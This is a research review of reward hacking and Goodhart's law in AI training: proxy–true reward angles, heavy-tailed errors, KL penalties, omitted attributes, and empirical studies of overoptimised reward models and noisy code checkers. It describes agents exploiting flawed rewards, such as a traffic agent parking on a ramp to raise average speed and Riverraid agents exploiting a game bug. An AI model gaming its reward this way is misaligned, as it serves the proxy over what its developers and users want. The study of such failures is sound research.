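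In the random environments, the rule prevented every fall, but it often gave up a lot of true reward. The table shows the loss compared with training to the end for one of the two optimisation methods, and the other gave nearly the same results.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 44% | 42% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 37% |
| Other grids | 31% | 22% |
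| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Random links between states | 10% | 0.1% |

Stopping early lost some runs everything that further training would have gained, but it increased true reward in others, by as much as 60% in one of the path grids. Most runs had no fall to prevent, so the rule could only reduce their true reward. Karwowski and colleagues say the rule is best suited to cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

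The guarantee depends on θ being an upper bound on the true angle. If the designers guess 5° and the truth is 12°, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. If they guess too high, they avoid the fall but stop training sooner than necessary. They could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour, but this is expensive. A more efficient plan is to train until the rule requires them to stop, collect more expert judgements, build a better proxy with a smaller θ, and resume training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if the angle keeps shrinking towards zero, but they leave most of the practical work for later.

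Limiting an agent's capabilities might have a similar effect to stopping early. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the capabilities are limited enough, some proxy beats a no-information baseline, even when designers can communicate very little about what they want.

### A jump in the optimum and a jump in behaviour

The school's best option jumps from A to B at 11.3°, but its behaviour need not change abruptly. Suppose an agent chooses between two policies by the forager's exponential rule, with β in place of k. If one policy's proxy score is 0.1 higher, the probability that the agent chooses it rises steeply but continuously with β, from 52% at β = 1 to 73% at β = 10 and over 99.99% at β = 100.

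The next table applies the same rule to all three corners of the triangle, again with h = 40, and gives expected true value.

| Strength of optimisation β | True value at 11° | True value at 12° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.1 the two schools are hard to tell apart. At 12°, true value peaks at about 5.6 when β is around 0.35 and then declines. The decline begins long before it is complete, so someone who kept measuring true value would get some warning, unlike when the school always picks the option with the highest score.

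Someone who watched only the proxy score would see nothing unusual, because A and B both score about 9.8 at the angle where the optimum flips. The highest available score therefore doesn't jump, even though true value does. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves general versions of these results. A small change in the reward changes the values of the best actions by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount. But where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other.

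Xu also proves that the jump disappears if training includes a bonus for behaving randomly. The bonus produces the same exponential rule, with β equal to one divided by the bonus's weight. If no reward changes by more than d, the probability that moves between actions is at most βd / (2(1 − γ)). For a single decision, where γ = 0, a reward change of 0.1 at β = 10 can move at most 50 percentage points of probability. The real movement can come close to that limit. If one policy's score rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1, so that the lead switches, the first policy's share goes from 27% to 73%. At β = 100 behaviour is still continuous, but this no longer helps predict it, because the formula's limit is 500 percentage points and probability can't move by more than 100.

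Xu suggests that such jumps explain some abrupt shifts in language models' behaviour after their rewards change. But the size of the reward change in the main example is unknown, as Xu acknowledges, so the example illustrates the theory without testing it.

Under the exponential rule, true value can change direction more than once as selection gets stronger. For example, four answers could have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 0, 10, 0 and 10, with each answer rarer than the one before by a growing factor. As β increases, each answer in turn becomes the most likely choice, so true value rises, falls and then rises again. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper about choosing among a model's answers by their proxy scores, true value changes direction at most once. That can't hold for every set of options, because it depends on how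 true value varies with the proxy score, which designers usually don't know.

### Measuring the angle where the agent has been

A reader of the online post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected to its measure of distance between rewards, the projected angle, because it gives equal weight to all states and actions, including ones that rarely occur. The reader thought two goals are close only if they agree about likely futures. The reply was that equal weighting follows naturally from the mathematics.

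Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a measure closer to what the reader wanted. They replace the angle with the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a known *reference policy* visits. They then prove that a new policy improves true reward over the reference policy by at least

r·P − √(1 − r²)·D.

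Here P is how much the new policy improves the proxy, and D is how far it moves away from the reference policy in ways that don't affect the proxy. Both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of one under the reference policy. Since r behaves like cos θ and √(1 − r²) like sin θ, the geometry is the same as in the angle picture. P is movement along the proxy and counts in a policy's favour, while D is sideways movement and counts against it. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective of the same form for their own angle.

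With r = 0.98 (an angle of about 11.5°) and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.58 when D is 2 and falls to zero when D reaches about 4.9. Liu and colleagues train agents to do well under the worst true reward that fits the correlation. In five test environments, these agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that only penalises distance from the reference policy.

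The guarantee covers only policies that do things the reference policy also did. For any other policy, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. If the reference policy describes a school that has never interfered with the marking, we can't infer anything about option B from a correlation of 0.98 in the school's records.

Staying close to a safe policy has another drawback, which *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines in four small grid environments. In each one, the researchers trained a safe policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one that maximised the true reward. They then looked for a distance penalty under which the truly best policy would score higher than the other two. In many cases no such penalty existed. This can happen, for example, when the exploit scores higher on the flawed reward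 than the truly best policy and is no farther from the safe policy. Whatever the penalty, either the exploit or the safe policy then scores highest.

The polytope model also has limits. Every run that Karwowski and colleagues report used a small, finite environment, random rewards and a fixed set of options. The model adds up reward step by step, so it cannot represent people who care less about each further gain. When an agent discovers a new action, it adds new entries to both reward lists, which may change the angle between them. The triangle avoids this problem only by assuming that θ stays fixed while h grows.

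## Whether true value becomes random when the proxy is extreme

In the triangle, geometry fixed how much pupils would learn once the school started to cheat. Carlsmith's reconstruction of the regime-change view predicts instead that an option with the highest possible proxy score is on average no better than one picked at random. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error in the proxy. An option's proxy score U is the sum of its true value V and an error E. An extreme U can come from an extreme V, an extreme E or some of each, so the answer depends on which of these is most likely.

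### Bell-curve errors

Suppose V and E are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for V and 0.25 for E. The formula for exam scores then gives an expected V of 0.8u at a proxy score of u, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The expected true value is 4 at a score of 5 and 8 at a score of 10, and it keeps rising without limit as the score rises.

True value keeps rising because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its ends. An error of 5 would be ten standard deviations from the average, so at a score of 5, V = 4 with E = 1 is about 10¹⁷ times as likely as V = 0 with E = 5.

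The option with the highest U is still usually not the one with the highest V. Among a million options, the same one comes first on both measures only about one time in five. The top U is about 5.4 on average, and an option with that score has an expected V of about 4.35. The highest V is about 4.86 on average, and about seven options have a V above 4.35. Many more options have a slightly lower V than have an exceptional one, and one of them usually has a large enough positive error to get the highest U. This effect is described as "the tails come apart". On a scatter plot with U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical, the points form a tilted ellipse, and the point farthest to the right is usually not the highest.

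The correlation between proxy and true value also falls among the top scorers, but true value doesn't become random.

| Group | Correlation between U and V | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.89 | 0 |
| Top 1% by proxy score | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Top millionth by proxy score | 0.36 | 4.4 |

Among the top millionth of options by proxy score, the scores are nearly the same, so luck accounts for most of the differences in true value. The group is still far better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the correlation between proxy and true value falls to zero in this case, but extremely slowly. Someone who measured the correlation only among the best-scoring options could easily conclude, wrongly, that the proxy had stopped working.

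### Heavy-tailed errors

Now suppose large errors are much more common, so the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ once x is large. To reach a proxy score of 10, an option with V = 2 needs an error of 8, and an option with V = 0 needs an error of 10. The smaller error is about twice as likely, so a score of 10 is still evidence that an option is the better one. To reach a score of 1000, the two options need errors of 998 and 1000. Those are almost equally likely, so a score of 1000 gives almost no information about which option is better.

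If V follows the same bell curve as before, mild selection raises its average, but this benefit shrinks towards zero as selection gets stronger. The average V is about 0.31 for options that score at least 10, about 0.03 for those that score at least 100, and about 0.003 for those that score at least 1000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It assumes that V and E are independent and that V has a finite average. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme values of V must also become rare faster than extreme errors, by more than a linear factor. Then, as the threshold t rises, the average V of the options with U ≥ t returns to the average V of all options, so in the limit selecting on the proxy is no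 better than not selecting.

The proof considers four ranges of V, separated by a distance h that grows with t, but much more slowly.

- If V is below −h, the option needs an unusually low V and an error even larger than t, and both are unlikely.
- If V is between −h and h, the error must be close to t. The error's distribution is so flat at that distance that every V in this range has nearly the same chance of passing.
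- If V is between h and t − h, both V and the error must be fairly large, which is less likely than a single huge error.
- If V is above t − h, true value must provide nearly the whole score, which is much rarer than an error doing so.

Nearly all the options that pass the threshold therefore have a V between −h and h, distributed almost exactly as it was before selection.

As long as V and E are independent, selection also can't lower the average V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online post with an early version of the proof, explains why. For any given error, an option passes only if its V is high enough to make up the rest of the score. This removes only the lowest values of V, so it can't lower the average.

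One reader of this work thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for returning to the average. The name echoes catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. How bad an average outcome would be depends on what the options are, as with Carlsmith's random point.

### Between steady gain and no gain

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential curve, as a bell curve's does, and V has a finite average but no upper limit, then harder selection raises average V without limit.

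Errors whose tails fall off exponentially lie between these cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Whether or Where?* for true values with an upper limit. As selection becomes extreme, the average true value approaches that limit if errors follow a bell curve, returns to its original level if they are heavy-tailed, and levels off in between if they are exponential. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and an error one unit larger is e times rarer. A wrong answer needs one more unit of error than a right one to reach the same high score, so at any high score a right answer is e times as likely. The share of right answers therefore levels off at e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

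The tail of V matters as well as the tail of E. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, an extreme score almost certainly comes from a high true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and true value among top scorers then rises towards one, provided the goal and the error both follow power laws. When the error has a much thicker tail than the goal, the correlation becomes negative.

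They also give a rule of thumb for how strictly to select when errors follow a power law and the goal has an upper limit. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9 overall, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the cutoff is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the correlation turns negative only among the top one in four million. Deciding how strictly to select therefore requires some knowledge of the tails as well as the correlation over all options.

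Extreme values can also coincide because they have a common cause. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. One essayist estimated that if success in different fields were independent, the expected number of people at the top of four fields would be about 10⁻¹¹, yet there have been several. The estimate is crude because the essayist chose the people and their fields after the fact. But success in one field can help people enter another, as Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding led to film roles. Similarly, the highest proxy scores could still come with high true value if the same cause produced both. The essayist didn't know whether AI training works like this, and an ordinary correlation isn't enough to tell.

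### Penalties for straying from the starting model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers. They usually subtract a penalty from the score based on how far the model has moved from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They hope a model that stays close to its starting point won't find answers that the reward model badly overrates.

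Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves at least that reward within that divergence. Suppose again that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. One policy scores above 1000 on one answer in 100 and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Another does the same but scores above a million on one answer in 100,000. Each raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for the first policy and only 0.0003 for the second, so the policy with the more extreme exploit stays closer to the starting model. Choosing the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of about 0.19.

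The second policy leaves 99,999 of every 100,000 answers as good as before, so it gains almost no true value despite its enormous reward, provided that true value isn't heavy-tailed too. The penalty works much better if errors are independent of true value and both have light tails. In that case, as developers relax the penalty, the best policy's true value rises without limit, assuming that true value has no upper limit.

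The theorem shows that such exploits exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a model under an ordinary penalty would more likely keep moving away from its starting point, possibly gaining true value as it did so. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence, which limits how much light-tailed true value a policy can gain but still lets a heavy-tailed reward rise without limit.

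Developers could cap the reward, but this can create a new mismatch between the reward and what they want. A stock-trading agent that gets no more reward for a huge profit than for a moderate one, and no larger penalty for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one, has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

Choosing the best of n answers doesn't allow the same exploit, because it can make any given answer at most n times as likely. When n is a million, an answer with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁸ still has at most a 10⁻¹² chance of being chosen. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that under best-of-n selection, the reward can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of n for a broad class of rewards. The class includes some heavy-tailed rewards but not power laws. This limit on reward doesn't guarantee that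 true value grows at all.

### When the error depends on true value

Independence is a strong assumption. An expert can usually judge a research proposal fairly well, but not if the proposal uses superhuman psychological manipulation. The expert's error is then large because the proposal is bad and its author wanted to hide this, so the error depends on the proposal's true value.

Some dependence between the goal V and the error E is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy score, whatever their correlation. This can fail when the error varies more. If V has a variance of 1, E has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then the expected V at a proxy score of u is −0.25u, so selecting for higher proxy scores lowers the expected V from the start.

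Bell-curve errors can also do harm if they vary more for bad options than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, choosing the best of n answers helps at first and later does harm. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

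n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right (correct) and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 2 points higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, their best score catches up at about 7 answers. If it is 1.5, this takes about 3,000 answers, and if it is 1.25, about 80 trillion. A small difference in spread can therefore decide whether the problem ever appears in practice.

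Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for proxy errors that follow a bell curve whose spread depends on true value. As selection increases without limit, the selected option's true value approaches the level at which the errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, the optimiser does worse than random choice. In their simulations, this happened within 512 samples. In one case where true value declined, the proxy still ranked options with about 83% accuracy, so the problem can occur even when a proxy ranks options well overall.

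El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are more common where true value is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Checking the average error and its variance separately for good, mediocre and terrible options would not reveal the problem. The example shows that such a proxy is possible, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

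When the error depends on the goal, errors with a thicker tail don't always lead to a lower expected goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal that can't fall below zero and averages 1, with errors that tend to be larger when the goal is lower. Among options that score above 100 on the proxy, the expected goal is about 0.0001 in one version and about 0.000001 in another whose errors have a lighter tail. Large errors are the main reason for high scores in both versions, but they are more strongly associated with a low goal in the second.

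Kwa and colleagues give a milder example. True value, V, follows a bell curve, and the proxy makes bell-curve errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Under extreme selection, average V should approach 1, because options near the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach a given score, although the paper says it returns to zero. Either way, V stops rising even though the errors average zero and have light tails. If the proxy had made the same errors for every option, V would have risen without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for the best options made the outcome worse.

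### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a reason to expect errors to depend on true value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete proxy, people always want more of each attribute they value, every increase uses part of a shared budget, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

One of their examples is a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. It might then go through these stages.

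| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest level. Otherwise, the optimiser could raise its score by slightly reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts. The result isn't random, because the proxy optimum leaves no diversity on the platform, whereas a random way of running it would usually leave some.

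Driving an attribute to its minimum doesn't always lower true value overall, because gains in other attributes may make up for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees harm, which they call *compactness*. Roughly, it means that true value could not stay at any given level while some attribute fell without limit, even if attributes had no lowest levels. They prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that the lowest level of an omitted attribute is low enough.

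In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest levels may not be low enough for the harm to occur. In his example, true value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and neither can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If both start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that true value will fall.

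This condition is too strong because it excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth points out that optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is such a limit, and he proposes two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't reach the best possible outcome, but it may still improve on today. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The platform meets the Actual Balance condition because its true value started at 18 and can't exceed about 17.3 without any diversity.

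Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for many real proxies, since the present world is at least somewhat balanced. For example, a university department that published as many papers as possible, regardless of their significance, would probably do worse research than it does now. But the result concerns only where optimisation eventually leads, not how soon the harm would begin.

The model also assumes that every improvement uses up budget, so once the budget is spent, nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. As one reader objected, real changes can improve several things at once. This weakens the model's predictions about early stages, when there may still be many such changes to find.

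Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most and least at that point. Neth replies that people would have to be able to measure every attribute, and they use proxies because they can't. He prefers to stop optimising when things start getting worse and then build a better proxy. This would work only if people noticed the decline and the AI let them switch it off.

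### Which assumption fits learned rewards

The effect of extreme selection depends on the error as follows.

| Result | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|
| Steady gain | Independent errors with tails as light as a bell curve's, or true value with a much thicker tail than the errors |
| Gain that levels off | Independent errors with exponential tails, and true value with an upper limit |
| No gain over random choice | Independent, heavy-tailed errors, and true value with a much lighter tail |
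| Active harm | Errors that are more spread out or have thicker tails for bad options, or valuable attributes that the proxy omits and that compete for a shared budget |

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The distribution of rewards looked roughly like a bell curve when the Pythia model scored random strings and when Starling scored text written by another language model. The results for Starling on random strings were ambiguous.

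They also searched for texts that Starling would score too highly. Using the best one for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so it was useless as an exploit. But their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They also measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

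If the errors were also independent of true value, optimising these rewards should have produced a steady gain. But Gao and colleagues found that true value eventually fell when they optimised reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, perhaps because answers with large errors have features that people dislike. If so, a reward model's light tails are not enough to show that optimising it is safe.

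Gui and colleagues tested reward models on answers from four language models to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Declines at the highest scores were rare, and all of them were in programming. This is evidence against the idea that extreme selection usually makes true value random, at least for the amounts of selection they tested. But each question had only 32 answers, and a fault affecting only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of answers per question approaches 1,000.

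Their simulations show that the effect of a heavy tail can take many samples to appear. With one heavy-tailed error, true value was still rising at n = 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually return to the average. With the thickest tail they tested, most of the gain should have disappeared by then. According to their formula for how fast true value returns to the average, the first error, which has a thinner tail, would need about 10³² samples to lose as much of the gain.

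## Gradual and sudden failures in trained systems

Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards, and in four cases true value fell sharply once the agent's network passed a certain size. Gao and colleagues found that true value followed a smooth curve when they optimised language models against flawed reward models. Both results date from 2022 and concern systems that are small by today's standards. Later work has refined the smooth curves and has also found a threshold that depends on the quality of the reward rather than the power of the system.

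### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments. In the first, the agent drives some of the cars in highway traffic. In the second, it sets social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers defined a true reward for each environment, trained agents on a different reward, and then scored the agents on the true one. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

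| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on smooth driving | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on avoiding lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Outbreak | Too little weight on health | No | No |
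| Outbreak | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Four of these proxies measure the right things but give one of them too little weight, and true reward fell for only one of these proxies. Each of the other five leaves something out, replaces it with a substitute, or measures it in only one place, and true reward fell for four of them. This fits Katja Grace's suggestion that small errors are less dangerous than missing components, although nine hand-built proxies are not much evidence.

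All these failures were systematic, because the agents had found consistent ways to score well, but some were quite mild. In the outbreak case, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because strict rules are politically damaging when few people are visibly ill. In the diabetes case, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

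One flawed proxy worked well. Pan and colleagues rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived much longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could kill it.)

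Training time and the quality of the agent's information also mattered, along with network size. With the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm. In the outbreak, increasing the amount of random testing gave the agent better information about infections, but its proxy score stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly.

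### Why the car stayed on the ramp

In the best-known of the sudden cases, larger networks kept a car stopped on the ramp because they were rewarded for average speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 cars have to travel a kilometre of highway and one of them has to merge first. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second and arrive in about 56 seconds. If it waits, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. The average speed of all 20 cars is then 19 metres per second, so waiting scores higher on the proxy. But if the car is still waiting when the simulation ends after 300 seconds, the average commute rises from about 56 seconds to at least 62.5.

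With only five cars, waiting would give an average speed of 16, and merging would score higher on the proxy. The proxy optimum switches to waiting when there are more than ten cars, much as the school's optimum changed once it had enough control over the marking. But Pan and colleagues kept the traffic the same as they enlarged the networks. Every network could wait, and waiting always scored better than merging. The optimum therefore stayed the same as the networks grew, but whether training found it changed.

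This case is less clear as evidence about small mismatches. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations their agents encountered, and among the examples they checked, only this one had a negative correlation. A negative correlation corresponds to an angle of more than 90°, so a supporter of the fixed-angle view would expect such a proxy to do harm.

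That reply doesn't work for the other failures, since most of the correlations were clearly positive and true reward sometimes fell anyway. The correlations were still high for fully trained agents, but lower than for agents that had completed less than 1% of their training. So an observer would have measured a smaller mismatch early in training than later, even though neither reward formula had changed.

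### Smooth curves in language models

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

Besides the best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), they fitted one for language models trained against these proxies by reinforcement learning. With d again standing for distance from the starting model, true value followed

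d(α − β log d).

This curve also rises and then falls, but it falls more slowly. True value peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues don't think the formula holds for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Results improved smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The size of the language model being optimised mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and so gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but true value peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true value was almost the same. This is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found in their traffic simulation, although comparing only two sizes could easily miss a threshold.

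Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and beyond that point more data steadily improved them. This is something like a threshold, but it concerns the quality of the proxy rather than how hard the proxy is optimised.

Smoothness is also partly built into best-of-n selection. Doubling n can at most double the chance of choosing any given answer, so an exploit can't jump from rare to common at one value of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so its smooth curves are more informative.

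Under the formula for reinforcement learning, developers might delay the fall by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model at k equally spaced points along the way. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stayed the same each time and the distances added up, the final true value would increase by βd log k. The peak would then be k times as far away and k times as high. They didn't test this, and they expect it to fail if k is too large.

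### What later work changed

True value also rises and then falls under direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure true value and found that the same formula fitted. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence (d²), but a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for a gradual rise and fall is therefore better than the evidence for either formula.

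In that study, smaller models and models that had to stay close to their starting point relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an optimiser learns about them only from M comparisons. They prove that its gain in true value can't exceed

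σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the largest KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the smaller, harder optimisation can still help. Once K passes the other term, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain.

More data raises this limit very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula implies K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is roughly log n − 1, with ten times as many comparisons you can justify choosing among roughly ten times as many answers.

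To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgements. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true value that best-of-n selection reached at any n. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. This fell to about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form is again uncertain.

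These results give developers some idea of how far they can safely optimise, but the theorem only limits the gain. It doesn't predict how fast true value falls past the peak, or rule out a sudden drop. As in the 2022 study, the "true" objective was another model's score, so the experiment can't detect cases where that score is also too high.

### A threshold in the checker

Developers now often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For code, the checker usually runs a set of tests, which may miss a bug or reject a correct program. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examined how many such mistakes training can tolerate.

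In the method they studied, the model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of right answers that pass, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that pass. On average a right answer earns TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so right answers have an advantage of

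J = TPR − FPR.

If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, the simplest version of their theory says that p changes at the rate

−η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in this expression except J is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers. So if J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and if J is negative, they take over. At J = 0 the checker can't tell right from wrong, and training has no consistent direction.

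Rad and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of an accurate checker to produce different values of J. After 1,410 training steps, they tested the model on 594 other problems. Before training, it had solved about 12.8% of those on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that fail | Problems solved after training |
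|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The threshold at J = 0 is a level of mismatch, because J measures only how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The sign of J determines whether training makes the model better or worse, and more training moves it further in that direction. Doubling the training should produce a better model if J is 0.3 and a worse one if J is −0.1. In the ball model, the corresponding threshold is 90°.

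More training makes the threshold sharper. According to the theory, any checker with a positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect one, at least on problems the model already solves sometimes, although a checker with J = 0.5 takes about twice as long. After enough training, values of J just above and just below zero would therefore lead to opposite extremes. The experiment was too short to confirm this, and the models trained with positive J were still far apart when it ended.

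The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, with the model doing better when the checker's only mistakes were rejecting right answers. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but at that stage they disappear faster with the other checker. The equation better explains the early stages. If every problem is equally hard and the model solves 12.8% of them, σ is about 0.19 for the checker that never passes a wrong answer and 0.44 for the one that passes 70% of them. The model should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker. It gained 3.2 percentage points with the first checker and 1.8 with the second.

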